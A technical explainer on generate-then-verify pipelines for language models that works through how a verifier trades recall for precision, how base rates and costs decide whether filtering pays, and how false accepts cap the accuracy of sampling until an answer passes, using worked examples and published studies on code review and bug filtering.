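# Generate-then-verify pipelines for language models: when a verifier raises precision and what it costs in recall

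## What a generate-then-verify pipeline is and the terms used to judge one

In a generate-then-verify pipeline, a generator produces candidates and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The user sees only the accepted candidates. A candidate may be an answer to a question, a bug report, a factual claim or a citation. The generator is one or more language models. The verifier can be another language model or, where the task allows it, a test suite or a short program. It can also be the same model as the generator, run in a fresh context, meaning a new session in which it does not see the conversation that produced the candidate. The alternative is a single pass, where one model writes the final output and no separate check follows.

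Code review is a common use of a generate-then-verify pipeline. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase (a pull request), and a model reads the change and lists everything in it that might be a bug. Many of these reports will be wrong, for instance because a safeguard in another file prevents the supposed crash. A second step therefore checks each report against the relevant code and discards those it cannot confirm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a product that works this way. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, several agents (models that can open files and use tools on their own) read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the candidate problems against how the code actually behaves. The product merges duplicates, assigns each remaining problem a severity, and posts the results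 as comments on the pull request. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, and the price rises with the number of candidates that need verification.

### Two forms of the pipeline

In code review, the verifier filters a list of candidate bugs. A change may contain no bugs or several, so any number of candidates may survive, and the verifier can judge each one independently.

The other common form begins with a single question, such as a math problem. The generator samples many answers, and the pipeline submits one of them or none. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) explain that generation determines which solutions are available and verification determines which one the user gets. They also state the limit this puts on accuracy. Let H equal 1 if at least one answer in the pool is correct and 0 if none is. A selector that can only pick from the pool is never right when H is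 0, so its average accuracy cannot exceed the average of H. That average is the coverage, the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Filtering a list has the same limit because it cannot add a bug that no agent reported. To get around the limit, Tomihari and Ichikawa's method generates more answers when the pool looks unreliable. It gives the verifier's criticisms to the model, which writes three more candidates before the final choice. This beat plain selection in nine of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they tried.

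A pipeline that ranks its sampled answers always submits one, even if all of them are poor. If the verifier instead accepts or rejects each answer, it may reject them all. Delivering no answer in that case is called abstention, and a published result's figures depend on how such cases are scored. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, with 64 sampled answers per problem. When a verifier rejected all 64, the paper scored the problem as though the pipeline had drawn one of them at random. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a product that abstained in those cases would answer fewer questions than the paper's figures imply and would probably be right more often when it did answer.

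### Four cells and what to call them

We can define most of the terms with an invented example. Suppose a code change contains 10 real bugs. The generator writes 20 reports, of which 8 each describe a different real bug and 12 are wrong. The verifier accepts 6 of the 8 correct reports and 3 of the 12 wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct candidate (8)** | 6 real bugs reach the user | 2 real bugs lost in the check |
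| **Wrong candidate (12)** | 3 false accepts | 9 wrong reports removed |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are correct before any check, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The verifier's true accept rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate (6 of 8, or 75%), and its false accept rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one (3 of 12, or 25%). Zhou and colleagues instead report a true positive rate, which is t, and a true negative rate, which is 1 − f.

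The user cares about the precision and recall of the whole pipeline. Precision is the share of delivered items that are correct, here 6 of 9, or 67%. Recall is the share of all correct items that the pipeline delivers, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Those 10 include two bugs that are missing from the table because no report mentioned them. The verifier's t of 75% is the recall of the checking step alone. It is easy to mistake for the pipeline's recall because recall and the true positive rate are the same number in ordinary classification.

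Without the check, the user would have received all 20 reports, at 40% precision and 80% recall, so this verifier bought precision with recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, puts both in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.63 in the example. It gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a team for whom a missed security hole is far worse than ten wasted minutes.

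Verifier gain is the usual summary for sampled answers to a single question. It is the precision of accepted answers minus the generator's unfiltered accuracy. The precision ceiling is the highest accuracy that sampling until acceptance can reach with a given generator and verifier. It is below 100% whenever the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### The trouble with "false positive"

Anthropic's documentation uses "false positive" for a wrong bug report, which verification is meant to remove. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, a true positive is a correct answer that the verifier accepts, so a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. A "false positive rate" for the example above could therefore mean 60% (12 wrong reports among the 20 generated), 33% (3 wrong reports among the 9 delivered) or 25% (3 delivered among the 12 wrong ones). *Training Verifiers to Solve Math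 Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) uses "false positive" in a third sense, for a solution that reaches the right final number by faulty reasoning.

Two narrower terms avoid this confusion. A false alarm is a wrong finding that reaches the user, and a false accept is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts. If the verifier is the last step, every false accept becomes a false alarm, so the two counts are equal. The rates still differ because they have different denominators. A single pass has no verifier, so it can produce false alarms but not false accepts.

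This distinction helps in interpreting vendors' numbers. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reported that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is fairly weak evidence about false alarms, because the figure leaves out wrong findings that nobody marked. It also doesn't measure how many real bugs the agents never listed or the verifier threw away.

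### Why checking might be easier than producing

The pipeline rests on the assumption that judging a candidate is easier than producing a good one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives Sudoku as a prime example. Solving a puzzle means trying many digits against the constraints, whereas checking a completed standard grid only requires confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. For Sudoku generalized to grids of any size, solving is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large grid, but the time needed to check a solution grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size.

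Bug reports have some of this asymmetry too. A reviewer looking for bugs has to consider the whole change, whereas a report points to one place and one way of failing. Anthropic's announcement describes a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, a fault easy to miss in the change but "obvious once pointed out". However, it is mainly true reports that are easy to check. To reject a false one, the verifier may have to rule out every way the supposed crash could happen, which is closer to the much harder job of showing that code has no bug.

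A verifier can perform poorly even on a task that is easy to check. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models solve 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and then judge their own solutions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right in about 9% of all its attempts and about 26% of those it approved. The three smaller Qwen-2 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, gained essentially nothing, although a few lines of ordinary code would have made the same check without error. Current models are far stronger, so I would not apply these percentages to them, but one still needs to measure the verifier one is using.

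Obscure facts are different when the verifier has no source to consult. If a question asks for the winning lottery numbers for some evening in 2004, nothing in it constrains the answer, so a model that never stored the numbers has nothing to compare a candidate with. Song and colleagues suspected that factual questions in general work like this, and tested this on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but letting the models filter their own answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size.

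Later work complicates that result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that, for part of the training, a model could tell the true statement from a false one but could not yet produce the answer. They also tested commercial models on real records. The models could neither state nor check the numbers from old lottery draws, which people write very little about. They did better on basketball scores. For games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, so t is 0.80 and f is 0.12.

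A verifier with those rates seems useful, but a model that checks its own answers would probably do worse. Davidson and colleagues made their wrong scores by shifting real ones by up to ten points, whereas the models that Song and colleagues tested had to judge their own mistakes using the same faulty memory that had produced them. Davidson and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but they did find that after further training on an updated fact, models gave the new answer when asked but often still accepted the old one. An outdated claim is therefore a likely false accept.

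Some tasks are harder to verify than to generate. Wei gives the example of an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. He also points out that preparation can make verification easier. With an answer key, checking a competition math answer is trivial, and with good test cases, a reviewer doesn't have to read through code to see whether it works.

### Early history

The sampling form goes back at least to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to grade-school math problems with models from the GPT-3 family. They trained a generator briefly, so that its solutions stayed varied, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labeled each solution as correct or incorrect based only on its final answer, and trained a separate verifier to predict the label. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the one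 with the highest score. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early relative of today's code reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model to list problems in code, largely using programs into which paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Longer lists caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, a tradeoff the researchers compared to precision and recall. They added a setting for list length so users could choose the balance. In some trials, contractors used the model's list as a draft for their own review. They often deleted comments and less often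 added any, so they were in effect human verifiers. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

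## How a filter changes precision and recall

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's bug lists removed invented bugs and few real ones, but other filters remove far more correct candidates. Four numbers determine how much a filter raises precision and lowers recall: the base rate of the candidate list, the generator's recall, and the verifier's rates t and f.

In a hypothetical codebase with 50 real faults, a generator produces 100 candidate reports. Of these, 40 each describe a different real fault and 60 are wrong, so 10 faults go unreported. If the user received all 100 reports, precision would be 0.40, recall would be 40/50 = 0.80, and F1 would be 0.53.

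### The formulas for a filtered list

Let c be the number of correct candidates, w the number of wrong ones, and R the number of real items in existence, including those the generator missed. On average, the verifier keeps t × c correct candidates and f × w wrong ones. Recall after filtering is therefore

recall = (t × c) / R = t × the generator's recall

and precision is

precision = (t × c) / (t × c + f × w)

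The precision formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct items divided by the number of wrong ones. The unfiltered list has odds of 40/60, or 0.67. Filtering multiplies the odds by a single factor:

odds after filtering = (c / w) × (t / f)

To turn odds back into precision, divide them by themselves plus one.

On this list, a strong verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9, from 0.67 to 6, which raises precision to 6/7. A weak verifier with t = 0.7 and f = 0.5 multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

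| | Real faults delivered | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Strong verifier | 36 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Weak verifier | 28 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Any verifier with t greater than f raises precision, because it multiplies the odds by more than one. No verifier can raise recall, and one with t below 1 lowers it. The weak verifier raises precision but discards 12 real faults, and F1 ends slightly lower than it was before filtering.

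Precision depends on t and f only through their ratio. A much stricter verifier, with t = 0.45 and f = 0.05, would therefore have the same 86% precision as the strong one, but it would find only 18 of the 50 faults.

Published recall figures may also use a different definition. The appendix of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, gives the same precision formula, with the generator's accuracy as the base rate, but defines recall as t alone. By that definition, the strong verifier has a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 in the table above. An F1 calculated this way isn't comparable to the F1 of a single pass scored against all 50 faults.

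Both formulas treat t and f as fixed properties of the verifier, which is a simplification. A verifier is usually more likely to confirm an obvious fault than a subtle one, so its t is an average over a particular mix of candidates. A new generator produces a new mix, which may change both t and f.

### When F1 rises

In terms of counts, F1 is twice the number of correct items delivered, divided by the number of items delivered plus the number of real items in existence. Before filtering it is 2c / (c + w + R), and afterwards it is 2tc / (tc + fw + R). F1 rises if the second expression is larger than the first. Cross-multiplying gives

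t × (c + w + R) > t × c + f × w + R

and collecting terms leaves

(t − f) × w > (1 − t) × R

For the strong verifier, the left side is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and the right side is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so F1 rises. For the weak verifier, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12 and the right side is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so F1 falls. When a list has few wrong candidates, the left side is small, so even a good verifier can fail the test.

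Equivalently, filtering raises F1 exactly when the share of rejected candidates that are real is below half the F1 of the unfiltered list. The unfiltered F1 here is 0.53, so the threshold is about 27%. The weak verifier rejects 42 candidates, of which 12 (29%) are real. This is just above the threshold, so the weak verifier lowers F1. The strong verifier raises F1, since only 4 of the 58 candidates it rejects (7%) are real.

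Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for a classifier that gives each item an accurate probability of being correct. To maximize F1, the classifier should keep exactly those items whose probability is at least half the maximum achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%.

The rule can therefore keep an item in one batch and drop it in another. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being correct. If it is the most probable item in its batch, the rule keeps it. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the rule drops the item. Whether the rule kept a bug report would likewise depend on which other reports were in its batch.

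The half-F1 rule can also be written as an exchange rate. Filtering raises F1 when it removes more than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms for each real fault it loses. For the unfiltered list, that threshold is 2.75. The weak verifier removes 30 false alarms and loses 12 real faults, a ratio of 2.5, so it lowers F1. The strong verifier removes 54 and loses 4, a ratio of 13.5, so it raises F1. Anyone who tunes a filter on this list by F1 is in effect valuing a real fault at 2.75 false alarms. That rate changes as the list improves. After the strong verifier is applied it falls to 1.56, even though the faults and the people reading the reports are the same.

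In practice, a filter can fall close to this line. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from a static analyzer (a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it) at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reviewers at the company had judged 105 of the alarms real and 328 false. With no filter, precision is 0.24 and F1 is 0.39, counting only the bugs that the analyzer reported. When GPT-4o judged each alarm from a basic prompt, it kept 66% of the real bugs (t = 0.66) and 55% of the false alarms (f = 0.55). Precision rose to 0.28, but the filter discarded a third of the real bugs and F1 stayed at 0.39. The two sides of the condition are nearly equal, at 36.1 and 35.7.

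GPT-4o is an old model, but the method mattered more here. The same model reached an F1 of 0.83, with t = 0.75 and f = 0.02, as part of LLM4PFA. That system uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program could reach the suspect line, then has the model reason about whether those conditions can hold.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a worse guide than F1. Du and colleagues also tested LineVul, an older trained classifier, which reached 76% accuracy by labeling every alarm as false.

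### A second pass by the same verifier

Suppose the strong verifier checks the 42 surviving candidates again, and its errors are independent of those it made the first time. On average it keeps 32.4 of the 36 real faults and 0.6 of the 6 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.98 and recall falls to 0.65. Because only six wrong candidates were left to remove, F1 drops very slightly, though it still rounds to 0.78. The left side of the condition is now 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and the right side is still 5. A third pass would lower F1 to 0.74.

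In practice, errors are rarely independent. If a second pass repeats every verdict of the first, it doubles the cost without changing the results. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), at least 710 of 1,325 safe test programs were wrongly flagged by all three of the conventional bug scanners compared here. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced about 640 such cases, so the correlation is fairly mild. Two runs of one language model on the same code and report probably share many more of their mistakes.

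### The effect of a low base rate

The running example has a high base rate. Suppose instead that only 2% of candidates are correct, so a list of 1,000 contains 20 correct candidates and 980 wrong ones. The strong verifier keeps 18 of the correct candidates and 98 of the wrong ones, so precision is 18/116, or about 16%. The verifier's rates are the same as before, but more wrong candidates get through because the list contains far more of them.

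| Base rate | Precision after the strong verifier | Precision after the weak verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 48% |
| 20% | 69% | 26% |
| 10% | 50% | 13% |
| 5% | 32% | 7% |
| 2% | 16% | 3% |

The strong verifier has higher precision in every row. The base-rate odds multiply both verifiers' t/f equally, so the verifier with the higher t/f has higher precision at any base rate. A benchmark can therefore show which verifier will give the more precise list, if t and f carry over, but not whether that list will be worth reading. For example, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) calculated in *HALLMARK* that if 2% of citations were fabricated, only about 16% of the flags from the most precise independent citation checker they tested would be correct.

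The odds formula also gives the ratio t/f that a verifier needs to reach a target precision. At a 2% base rate the odds are 1 to 49, so t/f must be 49 for half of the filtered list to be correct. If t is 0.9, f has to be below 2%. For 80% of the list to be correct, f has to be below 0.5%, and measuring a rate that small with any confidence takes thousands of labeled wrong candidates. Improving the generator's list is often easier than finding such a verifier.

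Test sets tend to have higher base rates than real use. About 24% of the alarms in Tencent's dataset were real, but Du and colleagues had excluded many records with incomplete code. With those included, fewer than 10% were real. On the dataset, LLM4PFA running on Claude Opus 4 kept 88% of the real alarms (t = 0.88) and 6% of the false ones (f = 0.06), for a precision of 0.83. If t and f stayed the same at a base rate of 10%, precision would be about 0.62.

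The base rate also depends on what counts as correct. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security vulnerabilities, sent 45 vulnerability reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one described the problem backwards and proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The base rate for a second check of this list is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if ordinary bugs count too.

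These two definitions lead to opposite decisions about filtering. Suppose a verifier with the strong verifier's rates had checked the 45 reports. If only vulnerabilities count, precision would rise from 11% to about 53%, with an expected loss of half a vulnerability. If every real defect counts, the verifier would remove between three and four wrong reports and about four correct ones, and F1 would fall because most of the reports were already correct. A real verifier would have different rates under each definition, because separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs is a different task from separating real bugs from mistaken reports.

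The base rate also changes over time. Junk reports led curl to close its bug bounty in February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an earlier post on Stenberg's blog, the share of security reports that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. The project has since become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so part of the low rate in November reflects a change in the standard. A precision figure from the start of the year would have been a poor forecast for the autumn, even for a verifier whose t and f had not changed.

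### Replacing F1 with costs

F1 puts its own price on a missed fault, and that price shifts from list to list. It is better to set the price openly. OpenAI did this for the code reviewer that it trained as part of its Codex models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of showing a finding to a programmer as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

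C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids. C_human verification is the cost of checking the finding, which the programmer pays whether it is right or wrong. C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong finding does. Call these S, H and A, and let p be the probability that the finding is correct. Showing it is worthwhile when p × S − H − (1 − p) × A is positive, which is to say when

p > (H + A) / (S + A)

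Suppose a real bug caught in review saves 120 minutes of later work, a report takes 10 minutes to check, and a wrong report wastes another 5 minutes in distraction. The threshold is then 15/125, or 12%, so the reviewer should show a finding that is probably wrong if its chance of being correct is above 12%. The formula can also give a negative value for a finding that is certainly correct, whenever S is smaller than H. Trębacz and colleagues give a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook as a possible example.

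The same quantities settle whether a whole list needs a filter. Let V = S − H be the net value of a real finding to the person who reads it, and let C = H + A be the full cost of a false alarm. Let k be the cost of running the verifier on one candidate. A filter removes (1 − f) × w false alarms and loses (1 − t) × c real findings, so it pays when

(1 − f) × w × C > (1 − t) × c × V + (c + w) × k

For filtering to be worthwhile, the total cost of the false alarms removed must exceed the total value of the real findings lost plus the cost of checking. Faults that the generator never reported are not in this condition because filtering doesn't affect them. This makes it easier to use than the F1 condition, which depends on R, a number that is usually unknown.

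In the running example, the strong verifier removes 54 false alarms and loses 4 real faults. Ignoring the resources spent on checking, it helps as long as 54C is greater than 4V, which means a real finding must be worth less than 13.5 false alarms. The weak verifier removes 30 false alarms and loses 12 real faults, so its limit is 2.5. With the invented times above, V is 110 minutes and C is 15, so a real finding is worth about 7.3 false alarms. The strong verifier then saves 810 minutes and loses 440, while the weak one saves 450 and loses 1,320. The team would do better to read all 100 reports than to use the weak verifier.

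The cost of checking lowers these limits. If checking one candidate costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the strong verifier's limit drops from 13.5 to 11. Checking cost little in the Tencent study. The methods for which Du and colleagues report costs took at most $0.12 and two minutes per alarm, whereas a person needed 10 to 20 minutes. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would have removed about 308 false alarms and lost about 13 real bugs, which is about 24 false alarms per lost bug. At 10 to 20 minutes per false alarm, the filter is worth using unless missing a bug is worse than losing four to eight hours of work, as may well be the case for some crashes in a large advertising system.

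A low base rate makes filtering more attractive, but the filtered list may still not be worth reading. With 20 correct candidates in 1,000, the strong verifier removes 882 false alarms and loses only 2 real findings, so filtering is better unless one real finding outweighs more than 441 false alarms. The filtered list still contains 98 false alarms and 18 real findings, so reading it is worthwhile only if one real finding outweighs more than about 5.4 false alarms. One therefore has to compare the filtered list with delivering nothing as well as with the unfiltered list.

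### Choosing between measured filters

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on the same 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, the low-level code that controls a phone's hardware. Forty warnings were confirmed bugs and 160 were false. Two systems, BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, use the model to judge whether a warning is real. In the researchers' own system, EVIDENT, the model only writes a small program that sets up the suspect code for analysis. A conventional analyzer then examines that program, and EVIDENT rejects the warning only if the analyzer can rule out the error. The results below all use GPT-5.5. Precision, F1 and the break-even are calculated from the published counts, and F1 covers only the 40 known bugs.

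| Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost | Precision | F1 | Break-even (false alarms per lost bug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 11.2 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 9.1 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 | None |

Accuracy doesn't help in choosing among these filters, because rejecting all 200 warnings would have scored 80%, while the filters range from 71% (EVIDENT) to 76.5% (BugLens). BugLens removes 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but loses 14 more bugs, so it is the better choice only if missing a kernel bug is less harmful than keeping about 1.8 false alarms. Hardly anyone would rate a missed bug that low, since these are memory errors that an attacker might exploit.

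EVIDENT's measured loss rate of zero is probably somewhat too low. It lost none of 40 bugs, but a true loss rate of up to about 7% would still be plausible. Li and colleagues also developed the system's safeguards on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. Even at 7%, however, the break-even would be about 35 false alarms per lost bug, far above that of any other filter in the table.

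In the two Codex rows, telling the agent to put more weight on avoiding lost bugs saved seven bugs and let through one more false alarm. Making a verifier stricter or looser therefore does not always trade one error for the other in equal numbers. Such an instruction is worth trying before switching to a better verifier.

### When the costs are uncertain

Few teams know what a missed bug costs them. They can still test a range of values. Dividing the value of a filtered list by the number of candidates and by V gives, with b as the base rate and the cost of checking left out,

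t × b − f × (1 − b) × C / V

This is equivalent to the "net benefit" that *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) discusses, a measure used in medicine to decide when a test result justifies treatment. The paper recommends averaging over only the relevant part of the range of costs. In the running example, a team might be sure only that a real fault is worth between 5 and 10 false alarms. At 5, the net benefit is 0.28 with no filter, 0.35 with the strong verifier and 0.22 with the weak one. At 10, it is 0.34, 0.35 and 0.25. The strong verifier has the highest net benefit at both ends, so the team doesn't need a more exact estimate. If the range reached 20, the unfiltered list would be better at the upper end, with 0.37 against the strong verifier's 0.36.

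The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but a programmer who has met several in a row may stop reading the comments and miss the real findings too. Trębacz and colleagues say they accept modestly lower recall for higher precision because people bypass a noisy tool. The constant C therefore understates the harm done by a long list of poor reports, and a team that finds its filter close to break-even has some reason to keep it.

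The balance between precision and recall is different when no person reads the output. For the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, OpenAI prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms that would make programmers stop using a code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training checks and the reviewer for programmers as separate systems, and warn that a single verifier could fail at both jobs.

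## Sampling until an answer passes the check, and when a stronger model does better in one pass

When a verifier wrongly rejects a real bug report, the bug is lost. A pipeline that needs only one answer per question can recover from a wrong rejection, because the generator can produce another correct answer. It cannot recover from a false accept, because it submits the wrong answer and stops sampling. The false accept rate f therefore limits accuracy no matter how many answers are sampled, while a low true accept rate t mostly makes the pipeline slower and more expensive.

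### The success formula

Let p be the generator's accuracy on a question, meaning the probability that a single sample is correct. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability

a = t × p

and it is accepted, whether correct or wrong, with probability

s = a + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the generator draws N samples and the pipeline submits one of the accepted answers at random, or abstains if the verifier accepts none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of submitting a correct answer is

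success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in the large brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample. It rejects each sample with probability 1 − s, so it rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N. The factor a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is the precision formula for a filtered list with base rate p. As N grows, the probability of accepting at least one sample approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

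The pipeline can draw all N samples and pick an accepted one at random, or stop at the first acceptance. Both have the same probability of success, because the samples arrive in random order, but stopping early usually takes fewer samples. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that with no limit on N, stopping at the first acceptance takes an average of 1/s samples, where s is the probability that a sample is accepted.

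For a generator with p = 0.3 and the strong verifier from the previous section (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), a is 0.27, s is 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.79.

| Samples (N) | Coverage | Questions answered | Success | Success if f were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

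Most of the improvement comes from the first five samples, and going from 10 to 20 samples adds only about one percentage point. A model that is right 82% of the time in a single pass does better than this pipeline, however many samples the pipeline draws.

The pipeline can catch up with the stronger model only if the ratio t/f is high enough. The odds of a correct answer at the ceiling are p/(1 − p) × t/f, and the stronger model's odds are 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. The generator's own odds are 0.43, so t/f must be at least 10.6 to match the stronger model, and this verifier's is 9. If f fell from 0.10 to 0.08, the ceiling would rise to 83%, and the pipeline would overtake the stronger model at the twelfth sample. Twelve samples and their checks may well cost more than one pass by the stronger model.

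The last column of the table shows that removing every false accept would raise success by only two points at N = 2, but by about 18 points at N = 10. Iyengar proves that false accepts never reduce success by more than N × f, so a team that draws two samples per question has little reason to pay for a verifier with a lower f.

A lower t matters much less. The stricter verifier from the previous section, with t = 0.45 and f = 0.05, has the same 79% ceiling as the strong verifier but needs twice as many samples, 5.9 on average instead of 2.9. Comparing the two by t − f, a common summary of a verifier's quality, would therefore be misleading, since it is 0.8 for the strong verifier and 0.4 for the stricter one. Mukherjee and colleagues write the shortfall from perfect accuracy in terms of t − f, but their formula also divides by s, which is half as large for the stricter verifier.

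### One sample and a check

At N = 1 the formula reduces to t × p, which cannot exceed p, because a verifier that sees a single answer can reject it but cannot replace it. In the example, the check lowers the success rate from 0.30 to 0.27.

Iyengar found a larger drop on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software for an agent to fix. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of them. When a language model checked each fix and discarded those it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, so t was about 0.77. The same check became useful with several attempts per issue. The best policy was no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

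These figures count an abstention as a failure, which is often too harsh. Out of 100 questions, the example pipeline answers 34 at N = 1, with 27 right and 7 wrong, a precision of 79%. Without the check, it would answer all 100 and get 70 wrong. The verifier thus rejects 3 right answers and 63 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless a right answer is worth more than 21 times the harm of a wrong one. A service that can pass unanswered questions to a person would usually want this check, but the check would lower the pipeline's score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

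The precision of the submitted answers falls as the pipeline draws more samples, because real questions differ in difficulty. If every question were equally hard, precision would stay at 79% for every N, and more samples would only increase the share of questions that get an answer.

### The origin of the ceiling argument

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ceiling to question the hope, popular at the time, that a weak model could match a strong one given enough attempts. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that come with a few tests each. Extended versions of both benchmarks add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the ground truth. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and measured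 how often a solution that passed the original tests was correct.

That share is the precision ceiling, and it rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For some of the weaker models, it was lower than the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of samples could have brought them level with it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider there. Writing better tests for such tasks would raise the ceiling without changing the generator.

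Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate. Their rate is the share of passing solutions that are wrong, or 1 − a/s, which is easy to mistake for f. But f rose with the strength of the generator when Iyengar measured it on HumanEval for 17 models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents the increase in f as a replication of the earlier result, although the two rates have different denominators.

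Both findings can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. As an example with invented accuracies, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, the strong one is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31, and the tests accept every correct solution. About 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are then wrong, against 5% of the strong model's. A team that upgrades its generator has to measure f again, because the figure from the old generator will probably be too low.

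Iyengar found a partial remedy for verifiers that give a score. Nineteen reward models (models trained to score answers) rated math solutions from two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often, because its answers received higher scores whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. This remedy can't be applied to a test suite that returns only pass or fail, because there is no threshold to reset.

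### The best number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong answer does harm. They gave each correct submission a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and counted an abstention as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the calculation subtracted nothing for additional samples. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

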